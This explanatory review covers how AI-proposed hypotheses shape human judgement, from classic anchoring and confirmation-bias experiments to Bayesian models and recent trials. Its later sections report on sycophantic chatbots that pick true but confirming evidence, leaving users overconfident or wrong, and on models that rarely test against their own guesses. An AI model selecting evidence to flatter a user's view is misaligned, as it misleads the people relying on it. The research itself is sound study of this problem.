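# Anchoring and Confirmation Bias in AI-Assisted Analysis: How Hypotheses Proposed by Language Models Affect Human Judgement

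## What anchoring, confirmation bias and automation bias are

Doctors, financial analysts and fact-checkers all work out what best explains a set of facts. Many now do this with the help of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can propose an explanation within seconds. For decades before such programs existed, psychologists studied how early suggestions affect human judgement. Three of their terms recur in the newer research: anchoring, confirmation bias and automation bias.

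Suppose an analyst notices that a retailer's profit rose last year while the cash from its operations fell. The retailer may have stocked up ahead of a busy season, its customers may be paying later than they used to, or its managers may be recording sales too early. Before the analyst has written down any of these explanations, a chatbot suggests the extra stock as the cause.

The reply can mislead the analyst in several ways. The analyst may consider fewer hypotheses and never think of early booking. Or the analyst may think of it but search less for contrary evidence, looking only at the stock figures and stopping once they show that stock has risen. Or the analyst may see that customers' unpaid bills are growing much faster than sales, but give this too little weight against the chatbot's answer. A longer list of explanations would help an analyst who had not thought of early booking,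 but would do little for one who saw the unpaid bills and dismissed them. The final answer looks the same in each case, so a study that records only final answers cannot show which one happened.

### Anchoring

Anchoring means staying closer to a first suggestion than the evidence warrants. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic demonstration. Subjects watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw the number 10, and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

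People can anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The proposed explanation is that people multiply the first few terms and then adjust too little from that partial result. A person's own unfinished reasoning can therefore bias their judgement much as a number from someone else does, which matters for any procedure that asks people to form a view before they see the AI's.

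The wheel's number carries no information, so any shift towards it is a mistake. A language model's suggestion usually carries some, so an analyst may be right to shift towards it. To show anchoring on a model's answer, an experimenter has to know how large a shift the evidence justified, which is much harder to establish than with the wheel.

### Confirmation bias and the 2-4-6 task

Confirmation bias is seeking, reading or weighing evidence in favour of a hypothesis one already holds. The founding experiment concerns the seeking. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. After each set the students learned whether it fitted. They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. (Researchers have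 since had people play the same game with a chatbot.)

The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it at their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. The most common mistake was "increasing in intervals of two", which students reached by trying sets such as 8, 10, 12 and being told each time that the numbers fitted. Students whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four sets on average, compared with eight for those who got it right. Students who began with a wrong rule also tended to keep their first idea. For 18 of these 22 students, the reason they gave for their first set was at least part of the rule they announced.

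Ten of the thirteen students with a single wrong rule got the right one on their next announcement, after hearing that the first was wrong. But in more than half of all cases, the next set a student proposed still fitted the rule that Wason had just rejected, and three students offered the old rule again in new words. An analyst is worse off than these students because nobody is there to say that a hypothesis is wrong.

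Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the students were using an ordinary "positive test strategy", which means testing a hypothesis on cases where it predicts a "yes". Psychologists had for years taken the students' behaviour as proof that people avoid evidence against their beliefs. Whether the strategy misleads depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. Here, every set that fits the student's rule, "increasing by two", also fits the real rule, "increasing", so a positive test can never come back "no".

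This problem arises only when the belief is narrower than the truth. In one of their examples, a manufacturer believes that television commercials are the way to sell a product. If any visual advertising works, running more television commercials will never expose the mistake. If only prime-time commercials work, the belief is too broad, and only running television commercials can expose it. If the belief and the truth partly overlap, the manufacturer can expose the mistake either by running television commercials or by trying other methods.

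Klayman and Ha also worked out which test is the better bet for someone who does not know which situation they are in. Call the share of all cases that really have the property *t*, and suppose the hypothesis picks out about the same share. Then every case it wrongly includes has a counterpart that it wrongly leaves out. The wrong inclusions sit in the small group that the hypothesis covers, while the wrong omissions are scattered through everything else. If *z*⁺ is the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis and *z*⁻ the chance that a negative test does, it follows that

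*z*⁺ = *z*⁻ × (1 − *t*) / *t*

For a disease that affects one person in a hundred, looking for healthy people in the supposed risk group (a positive test) is 99 times as likely to refute the hypothesis as looking for patients among everyone else. The habit that misled Wason's students is therefore sensible for rare things, which are what diagnosis and fraud detection mostly deal with. It fails when the hypothesis is too narrow, as a specific, plausible first suggestion may well be.

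How people weigh evidence is a separate matter. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, found that people with strong views on a social issue tend to accept favourable evidence at face value and look for flaws in unfavourable evidence. Klayman and Ha's defence concerns only which cases to examine, and someone who examines the right cases can still explain away the results.

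### Automation bias

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without giving due weight to evidence against it. The term comes from 1990s aviation research by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five of their studies, distinguishes two errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because an automated aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite instruments that contradict it.

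In the central experiment, 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six. The students with the aid knew that it could make mistakes and that the instruments were always accurate.

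Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Blind faith does not explain this, because they underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82 percent when it was 94 percent on either count.

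Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) left this out when it presented the gap between the groups on events where the aid was wrong as grounds for alarm about cockpit design. The report's averages imply that the aid led to about eleven more correct responses when it was right and about six fewer when it was wrong. At those rates, it would have stopped helping overall once it was wrong on roughly one event in five, assuming that people relied on it as much as before. Most of the trials with language models need the same comparison, because a headline error figure for the cases where the model was wrong is of little use without the gains from the cases where it was right.

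Skitka used written scenarios to try to find out whether the students in the simulator had looked at the gauges and dismissed them, or had never looked. In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other. Each student made 18 choices, and the stated reliability of the computer and gauges varied from choice to choice. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average was 0.01, and people mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people do not discount contrary evidence they have seen, and that the errors in the simulator came from failing to look.

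That is encouraging if true, since it is easier to show someone a gauge reading than to change how they interpret it. But a scenario that states how reliable both sources are is very different from a busy cockpit. Some of the simulator errors that look like deference to a machine may also reflect a preference for acting. The aid in the simulator always recommended doing something, while the gauges generally implied doing nothing or doing something else. In two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear plant, people tended to favour whichever source called for action when acting seemed to have little downside or waiting seemed dangerous.

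Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots were also susceptible. In simulated flights in cockpits with electronic displays, the pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This suggests that the errors don't come only from failing to look, though some of those memories may have formed only when the pilots explained their actions. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Those who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

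In a study of 144 students that Skitka describes, three other obvious remedies made no difference: adding a second crew member, showing a "verify" prompt with every instruction, and telling students in training that they must verify. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions, on average 2.59 of six against 3.84 after the normal training, but they missed as many unprompted events as everyone else.

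### Whether thinking about rivals helps

When one explanation dominates, a natural remedy is to introduce a rival hypothesis, meaning a competing explanation of the same evidence. This worked well in a variant of Wason's task that Klayman and Ha describe. The experimenters labelled each set of numbers DAX or MED instead of saying whether it fitted the rule. Sets that fitted the old increasing rule were DAX and all others were MED, so the logic had not changed. But people now had two rules to find and ran positive tests on each, and far more of them solved the problem, even though they had not learned to try to disprove their own hypothesis.

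*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments. In one, people assessed new evidence on a social issue, and in the other they tested an impression of someone's personality. The researchers prompted some participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility stand out. In both experiments, this corrected bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Telling people to be fair doesn't give them an alternative to examine, and those who already think they are being fair can do little with the instruction.

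The same technique reduces anchoring. When Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked experts to list arguments against a number they had just seen, the number influenced their estimates less. They explain anchoring differently from Tversky and Kahneman. On their view, an anchor brings to mind knowledge that agrees with it, and listing objections brings to mind knowledge that doesn't, so anchoring and confirmation bias are closely related.

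Listing more alternatives can also increase bias. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker studied hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that the outcome was bound to happen. They asked people to list either two or ten ways in which an event might have turned out otherwise. People who listed two showed no significant bias. Those asked for ten found it hard and became more biased, presumably because the difficulty suggested that there were few other ways things could have gone. In a follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed four or twelve thoughts about a football game or the 2000 US presidential election. The increase in bias disappeared when they attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. Neither study tested anchoring on a suggested explanation, so applying these results to it is a guess. A chatbot that lists ten alternatives in a second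 would spare people the difficulty, but also the thinking that may have reduced bias in these experiments.

Intelligence agencies use a formal version of this remedy called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which the former CIA officer Richards Heuer set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. The analyst favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if the others have more evidence for them. In the retailer's case, a rise in stock would count for little if it was expected under all three explanations. A jump in unpaid bills would count against the full-warehouse explanation.

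The method is sound in principle, but controlled tests offer only limited support for it. Paul Lehner and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), found that it reduced confirmation bias only among participants with no professional experience of analysis. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned fifty working intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those who used it skipped some of its steps, the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and more prone to error. One weakness is that the table can only rank the hypotheses somebody has put in it, so an analyst who never thought of early booking will not find it by scoring the other two.

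### Reliance, and who goes first

Research on AI advice mostly measures how often people follow the model when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance). Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, attributes both to misplaced trust or distrust, and often to fixation on a single hypothesis. But neither measure proves that a person was biased in any particular case. Someone who sensibly follows a tool that is right 94 times in 100, and can't tell when it is wrong, will over-rely on it six times.

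The other distinction is whether the person sees the model's view before recording their own (AI-first) or after (human-first). The analyst with the chatbot was working AI-first. Going first protects the analyst's own list of explanations from the model's influence, but the analyst may then anchor on that list instead, as the example of the students' half-finished multiplication suggests. Miller reviews experiments on designs that make people think before they accept advice, including by making them decide first. These designs slightly reduced over-reliance but made no statistically significant difference to how well people did the task, and participants liked them least.

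## Formal models of how a proposed hypothesis shifts belief, and their tests

In simple cases, probability theory shows how far an AI's view should move a person.

Suppose A and B are the only possible explanations, and someone gives A a probability of 0.40 and B 0.60. A model that picks the right explanation 75 percent of the time, whichever one that is, then answers A. The person's initial odds on A are 2 to 3. The model answers A three times as often when A is true (75 percent) as when B is true (25 percent), so its answer multiplies the odds by three, to 2 to 1. The person's belief in A rises to 0.67, and they are right to switch from B to A because of the model's answer.

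Suppose evidence then appears that is four times as likely if B is true as if A is. The odds on A go from 2:1 to 1:2, and the belief in A falls from 0.67 to 0.33. This is lower than it was before the model's answer, because the new evidence favours B more strongly than the answer favoured A. Someone who stops at 0.50 has anchored because they have not lowered their belief far enough, even though raising it to 0.67 was not a mistake.

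The order in which someone sees the evidence and the model's answer should not affect their final belief. Someone who sees the evidence first drops to 0.14, then rises to the same 0.33 after seeing the model's answer. An experimenter can therefore give two groups the same items in different orders and compare their final beliefs. If the groups differ, at least one of them has weighed something wrongly, and the experimenter can conclude this without knowing how accurate the model is.

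One of the two assumptions behind the figure of 0.67 is that the person knows how accurate the model is on this kind of question. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), users carried their expectations of an AI from one task to the next, whereas rational agents would have started afresh. An analyst might likewise trust a chatbot's answers about fraud because it summarises reports well.

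The other assumption is that the model's mistakes are independent of the person's. Suppose someone gives A a probability of 0.6 because of one figure in the accounts, and the model answers A because of the same figure. Multiplying the odds by three would raise the probability to 0.82, though the person has learned nothing new.

### Anchoring as too much weight on the AI

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, turned this benchmark into a model of biased reasoning by adding an exponent to each part:

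final odds = (evidence)^α × (AI's answer)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Each bracket holds a ratio like those above, such as 3 to 1 for the AI's answer. For a perfect reasoner, all three exponents equal 1. Anchoring on the AI means β is above 1, and confirmation bias means γ is above 1.

If β is 2 in the example, the AI's answer multiplies the odds by nine instead of three. Belief in A rises to 0.86, and the later evidence lowers it only to 0.60. But someone with a β of 1 who gives the later evidence very little weight (an α of about 0.2) also ends at 0.60. Both people finish too close to the AI's answer, the first because they overweight that answer and the second because they underweight the later evidence. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to measure belief right after the AI's answer as well as at the end.

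Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by how often people agreed with the AI rather than by asking for probabilities, reasoning that a higher β makes agreement more likely. In their first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. The workers saw ten facts about each student, such as past failures and weekly hours of study, and the prediction of the AI, a simple statistical model. To induce anchoring, the researchers told the workers that the AI was 85 percent accurate and chose 15 practice cases consistent with that figure. On the 36 test cases, the AI was right only 58 percent of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct predictions.

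The researchers tested whether more time would help people reject those eight reversed predictions. The workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and could not move on early. They disagreed with the reversed predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25, a trend that only just reached statistical significance. On the other 28 cases they disagreed about 10 percent of the time however long they had, although the figures imply that the AI was wrong on seven of these too.

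Since time is limited in practice, the second experiment tested whether people should spend more of it on cases where the AI was less confident. Its 479 participants saw three facts about each student that the AI did not have, so they could correct it. One group worked without the AI and four worked with it. Of those four, the first had 18 seconds for every case, and the second had 10 or 25 seconds at random. The third had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. The fourth had the same schedule as the third and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high.

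Overall accuracy was almost the same without the AI (61.9 percent) as in the groups with it (61.0 to 61.9 percent), and the AI alone scored 60 percent. The groups differed more in cases where the AI was both wrong and unsure. People without the AI got 61.8 percent of these right, compared with 36.4 percent for people who had the AI and 18 seconds per case. Giving people 25 seconds for these cases raised the figure only to 37.5 percent, although extra time had looked promising in the first experiment. Adding the confidence label brought it to 43.8 percent. The label may account for most of the improvement, but no group saw it without the extra time, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

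### Whether following the AI was a mistake

Jason Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects that people in these experiments had good reason to follow the AI, because the researchers had told them it was 85 percent accurate and had arranged the practice cases to match. Collins argues that using this information does not count as a bias just because it makes a decision worse.

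Under the benchmark, an answer from a tool that is right 85 percent of the time multiplies the odds in favor of that answer by 5.7, so someone who believes the tool is that accurate should overrule it only when their own evidence makes them more than 85 percent sure it is wrong. At the AI's real accuracy in the second experiment, being just over 60 percent sure would have been enough. Many of the people who followed wrong predictions may therefore have reasoned well from a false claim about the AI's accuracy.

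Collins also doubts that disagreement measures adjustment, because a worker who starts from the AI's answer and moves away from it looks the same as one who defers unless there is a clear reason not to. More time could also increase disagreement without increasing adjustment, since someone who has read all ten facts has more evidence than someone who has read four and ought to overrule the AI more often. Collins finds that groups in the second experiment that followed less of the wrong advice also followed less of the right advice, which is why their overall scores were so close.

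Collins then argues that the usual problem is too little anchoring. In most statistical tasks the AI does better than an unaided person, and people who adjust its answers often make them worse. Collins cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. But they could have done worse by ignoring good advice or by following bad advice. To find out which, researchers need a record of what people believed before and after they saw the AI's answer.

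### How far people actually move

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) collected 60,252 such pairs of beliefs for *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, using a task very like the worked example. (The "DGP", or data-generating process, is the process that produces the advice.) They showed 377 US residents photographs of 160 faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. Participants then saw a prediction from an AI that was right 76 percent of the time, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer.

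People who leaned slightly against the AI's answer moved by only about 8 percentage points. By the benchmark, someone who thinks there is a 45 percent chance that a face is over 21 should go to about 69 percent when the AI says "over 21", but people in that range typically ended up around 53. People at the extremes moved too far. Those who were almost sure that a face was under 21 raised their estimate of the chance that it was over 21 from 2.5 percent on average to 32 percent when the AI disagreed, while the benchmark would raise it to about 7. Overall, the AI's advice raised the accuracy of people's judgements from 61.8 to 66.2 percent, well short of what they would have scored by copying it.

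Kovach and colleagues fitted a model of the same type as the one in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. The estimated weight was 0.51 on the AI and 0.78 on the person's own view, so people underweighted the AI, the reverse of anchoring on it. But the model described the data poorly, capturing only 42 percent of the variation that any rule could have predicted. A simpler rule captured 91 percent. Under that rule, people who already agree with the AI keep their estimate, and people who disagree move part of the way towards 50 percent. The person in the worked example would go from 0.40 to about 0.46, so the advice would weaken their opinion without ever reversing it. The first type of model still described about a third of people better than the simpler rule did.

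It is hard to say how irrational this is. The researchers told half of the participants how accurate the AI was, which made little difference to how they revised their beliefs. But even that half didn't know how often the AI is right about faces like the one on the screen, which is needed for the benchmark. The AI and the participant judged the same photograph, and a face that misleads one may well mislead the other. Depending on what participants assumed about this, almost any revision can count as rational. The exception is revising a belief of exactly 0 or 100 percent, which no evidence should change. Participants did move away from these extremes, though a zero on a slider may just mean "very unlikely".

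Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of shared evidence directly in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, and judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates towards the AI's, but did not make those estimates more accurate on average.

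Some of the radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the AI, so the researchers could estimate what its prediction should have added to each person's own reading. In the best-fitting model, the weights were 0.26 on the AI's prediction and 0.88 on the radiologist's own reading. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray as their own reading.

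Underweighting alone would not have cancelled out the AI's benefit, because someone who adjusts their belief too little still moves in the right direction and gains something. Counting shared evidence twice, however, can move a person in the wrong direction. For example, a prediction of 40 percent for a rare disease may seem worrying, but it may be reassuring to a radiologist who has already seen the shadow that produced it. The results fit this account. The AI helped when it was confident that there was no disease and did harm when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

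None of this rules out anchoring. Neither study gave people new evidence against the AI's answer after they had seen it, so both measured how much belief in the answer rose, but not whether it would fall again. A person could give advice too little weight when it arrives and still hold on to it after contrary evidence appears.

### Sycophancy as a biased sample

The AI in the face experiment would have given the same answer whatever the participant thought, but chatbots are often sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with what the user has said or implied. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat this as a problem with how a chatbot selects evidence. Everything the chatbot offers may be true, but it selects what to offer based on the user's hypothesis.

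Their proof concerns a perfectly rational user. This user has seen some initial evidence, *d*₀, and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability, *p*(*h* | *d*₀). The user tells the chatbot one hypothesis, *h*\*, with a chance equal to their belief in it, so a user who is 70 percent sure of something has a 70 percent chance of saying it. The chatbot replies with a new example, *d*₁. An unbiased chatbot would draw the example from whatever process is really at work. A sycophantic one draws it from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the examples to expect if the user were right. The user does not know this and applies Bayes' rule as usual:

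*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀) / Σ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*′) *p*(*h*′ | *d*₀)

The sum runs over all the hypotheses *h*′. To find the average belief across many such users, we multiply this expression by the chance that each example turns up, and add up the results. A given example turns up when a user states some hypothesis and the chatbot then picks that example to fit it, so its chance is

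Σ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*\*) *p*(*h*\* | *d*₀)

This sum equals the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel and leave *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀). Summing that over every possible example gives *p*(*h* | *d*₀), because the probabilities of all the examples under any one hypothesis add up to one. The average belief is therefore the same as it was before the conversation with the chatbot. The calculation does not depend on which hypothesis is true, so the conversation cannot bring users as a group closer to the truth.

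Each user still becomes more certain. The examples all come from *h*\* and are, on average, more likely under *h*\* than under its rivals, so belief concentrates on whichever hypothesis the user stated.

Suppose that a narrow rule allows 10 number triples, and that a broad rule, which is the true one, allows those 10 and 90 others. A user starts with even odds on the two rules. Each of the 10 shared triples has a 1 in 10 chance of coming up under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad rule, so seeing one multiplies the odds on the narrow rule by ten. Seeing two raises the odds to 100 to 1, which leaves the user 99 percent sure of a false rule even though both examples are genuine. A random triple from the broad rule would have refuted the narrow one nine times in ten.

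The average belief in the narrow rule stays at 0.50 here too. Half of the users state the narrow rule, see a triple that fits both rules and become 91 percent sure of the narrow one. The other half state the broad rule and see a random triple that fits it. For nine in ten of them, the triple breaks the narrow rule, so they reject that rule. The remaining tenth see a triple that fits both rules and also become 91 percent sure of the narrow one. In total, 55 percent of users end up 91 percent sure of the narrow rule, so the average is 0.55 × 0.91, or 0.50. With an unbiased chatbot, it would have fallen to 0.09.

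Users go wrong here only because they misjudge how the chatbot chooses its examples. Someone who knew that it always chose triples to fit the stated rule would expect a fitting triple whichever rule was true, and so would not change the odds they assign to each rule. In Wason's original number game, students picked unhelpful tests themselves, whereas here the chatbot picks them for a user who may have no confirmation bias.

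The result about averages assumes that users state hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If they always state the hypothesis they think most likely, the average can move away from the truth. For example, everyone who is 60 percent sure of the narrow rule would name it, and a single reply would raise their confidence to 94 percent.

### The number game with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people recruited online. Participants played a version of the 2-4-6 game with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds they saw a triple, said what they thought the rule was, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The first triple was always 2, 4, 6, so each person saw only two new ones. The researchers assigned people to five versions of the chatbot:

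| Version | How it chose the new triples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Took them from a fixed list of random even-number triples | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Made them fit the true rule but break the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Had no instructions about triples, but praised the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Made them fit both the true rule and the person's guess | 8.4% |
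| Default | Had no special instructions | 5.9% |

Confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points between the first and last rounds with the confirming chatbot, and by 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with random triples. Even among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one. Seven in ten people given random triples still missed the rule, but they became much less sure of their wrong answers.

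The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. The difference in discovery between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots, which the theory predicts, was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). Discovery was significantly lower with the default chatbot than with the disconfirming one, but only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The 23.6-point gap between random triples and the default chatbot is far too large to be due to chance, although Batista and Griffiths had not listed that comparison among their main hypotheses beforehand.

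With random triples, 16.1 percent of people left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent with the confirming chatbot. If the people who left were the ones who were stuck, the random group's results look better than they should. But this cannot explain the main finding, because the random group's discovery rate would still have been about 25 percent even if 16 percent of the group had left before giving a final answer and none of them would have found the rule.

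Batista and Griffiths conclude that an ordinary chatbot behaves much like one instructed to confirm what people think. The similar results are consistent with this but are indirect evidence, because the researchers compared users' outcomes rather than the triples that the two chatbots chose. Their test of whether the two discovery rates were equivalent was also lenient. It allowed a difference of up to 11.9 points, more than the 8.2-point gap between the default and disconfirming chatbots that they treat as real. People who used the agreeable chatbot, which gave extra praise, found the rule at least as often as people who used the default version, which suggests that flattery was not the main problem.

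### Why contradicting people worked less well than random examples

Surprisingly, the disconfirming chatbot did much worse than a list of random triples. For the 10 and 100 triples, a random draw refutes the narrow rule nine times in ten, while a triple chosen to break the rule always refutes it.

One likely reason is that a contradicting triple only has to break the rule the person has just stated. Batista and Griffiths give the example of answering "increases by 2" with 2, 8, 14. This rules out the guess, but the numbers still increase in equal steps, so the person might next suggest "even numbers going up" or "even numbers in equal steps". Both count as wrong, because the researchers accepted only answers whose sole requirement was that the numbers be even. People get just two new triples, so ruling out one wrong guess at a time brings them little closer to the rule.

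A random triple, which isn't chosen to test any particular guess, can rule out several at once. If the order is also random, three different even numbers are in ascending order only one time in six. Most such triples would immediately rule out "going up", along with most ideas about spacing.

The chatbot also could not fully follow the disconfirming instructions when someone had already found the answer, because no triple can fit the rule "all even" and break the guess "all even". It may have led some people to abandon a correct answer. Batista and Griffiths do not report which wrong answers people gave with each chatbot, so these explanations are guesses.

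If the first explanation is right, it matters for anyone who asks a chatbot to argue against them, because their hypothesis still determines what evidence they see. An analyst who thinks extra stock explains a retailer's missing cash could ask for one fact that contradicts this, and might then settle on a similar explanation that is also wrong. A random sample of the retailer's transactions could expose mistakes that neither the analyst nor the chatbot had thought of. Random sampling worked easily in the experiment because the researchers knew the rule and could guarantee that every random triple was informative, but most of a real company's transactions would fit any explanation.

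### True statements and forewarned users

The number game is abstract, and participants have little invested in their guesses. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) examined personal disputes. People who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. This happened both in invented disputes and in real conflicts of their own that participants discussed with an AI. Such disputes have no agreed correct answer to check against, so the experiments show that confidence rose but not that the increase was misplaced.

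Two natural safeguards are to make chatbots stick to the truth and to warn users about sycophancy. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested both in computer simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. In each round, a simulated user gives an opinion on a yes-or-no question. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. In some share of the rounds it is sycophantic and says whatever best supports the user's opinion, and in the rest it picks at random. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy and counted how often users became at least 99 percent sure of the wrong answer within 100 rounds.

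Banning false statements reduced the number of deluded users but did not eliminate them. When a user voices the wrong opinion, a randomly chosen piece of evidence supports it 40 percent of the time. A sycophantic chatbot can find support whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence available to it supports that opinion, which happens 64 percent of the time. A user who treats these replies as a fair sample of the evidence will tend to drift further from the truth. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only one round in ten left more users deluded than an impartial one did.

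Warning users about sycophancy also helped. The warned users knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but had to infer from the conversation how often it was being sycophantic. When the chatbot could make things up and was sycophantic in 10 to 50 percent of rounds, they were still deluded more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 percent, the risk of delusion fell because constant agreement made the sycophancy easier to detect.

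With both safeguards, delusion was rarer than among users with no warning, but it still became more common as sycophancy increased. Forewarned users were also more likely to be misled by the truthful chatbot than by the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective use of true facts is harder to detect than invention. The simulated users had no other source of information, which makes them more vulnerable than people who can look elsewhere. But merely fact-checking the truthful chatbot would not have helped them, because everything it said was true.

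## How varied and how self-critical models' own hypotheses are

A language model can widen an analyst's view only if its hypotheses are varied and it looks for evidence against them. In 2026 several research teams tested models for both, mostly without human users.

### Whether models try to refute their own guesses

In the last section's number game, a chatbot chose examples for a person. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had models play the game themselves. Each model was given three numbers that fitted a hidden rule and had 45 turns to find the rule. In each turn it gave its current guess, proposed three new numbers and was told whether they fitted. The first three numbers always fitted at least four different rules, so they were not enough to identify the right one.

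The paper appeared in April 2026 and covers eight models from 2024 and 2025. Three of them played both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, making eleven set-ups in total. The weakest (Qwen3-8B without thinking) solved 6 percent of the games, GPT-4o solved 11 percent, and the strongest (Gemini 2.5 Pro) solved 73 percent.

All eleven set-ups mostly proposed sets that fit their own guess. For every set that fit their guess, they proposed between 0.14 and 0.72 sets that did not. The same ratio averaged 1.79 among Wason's students whose first announcement was right and 0.24 among those whose first announcement was wrong. Set-ups that more often proposed sets that did not fit their guess also tended to solve more games.

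This measure treats every positive test as a sign of bias, which Klayman and Ha showed to be too harsh. Jhaveri and colleagues accept the point but argue that their hidden rules were generally broad, which is when positive tests fail. Thinking mode is a bigger complication. Switching it on raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33 to 41 percent, while the share of tests that went against its guess fell from a third to an eighth. One-sided testing therefore can't be the only reason models miss the rule.

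The researchers tried two remedies psychologists had developed for people. One was an instruction to pick a property of the model's last set and build a new set with the opposite property. The other was the DAX and MED version of the game, which gives the player two rules to find. In the six set-ups with thinking, the remedies raised average success from 42 to 56 percent. In the other five, success averaged about 19 percent without help, 25 percent with the opposites instruction and 13 percent with DAX and MED.

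Jhaveri and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models on records of their own games played under the opposites instruction. After the training, the smaller one was better at correcting its mistakes in mathematics. With up to five more tries after a wrong answer, it solved 60 percent of the problems from a 2025 competition, up from 33 percent. The larger model's gain, from 73 to 80 percent, may be due to chance. In these tests, however, someone told the model that its answer was wrong, which an analyst relying on a model usually can't do.

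### How search results and earlier work steer a model

Many models now answer questions by searching through documents, so they choose their evidence as they go. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten newer models this way in November, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models searched small collections of invented documents about fictional people and events, so they could not answer from memory.

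One question was who had directed a symposium in 2003. Two short documents named the wrong person and three named the right one. The model's first search always returned one document with the right name, one with the wrong name and one that was irrelevant. The researchers changed only whether the right or the wrong name came first.

When the wrong document came first, nine of the ten models gave the wrong name more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, had too many missing responses to tell. When the researchers gave the models all five relevant documents in full, with no searching, they detected an effect of order in only one model.

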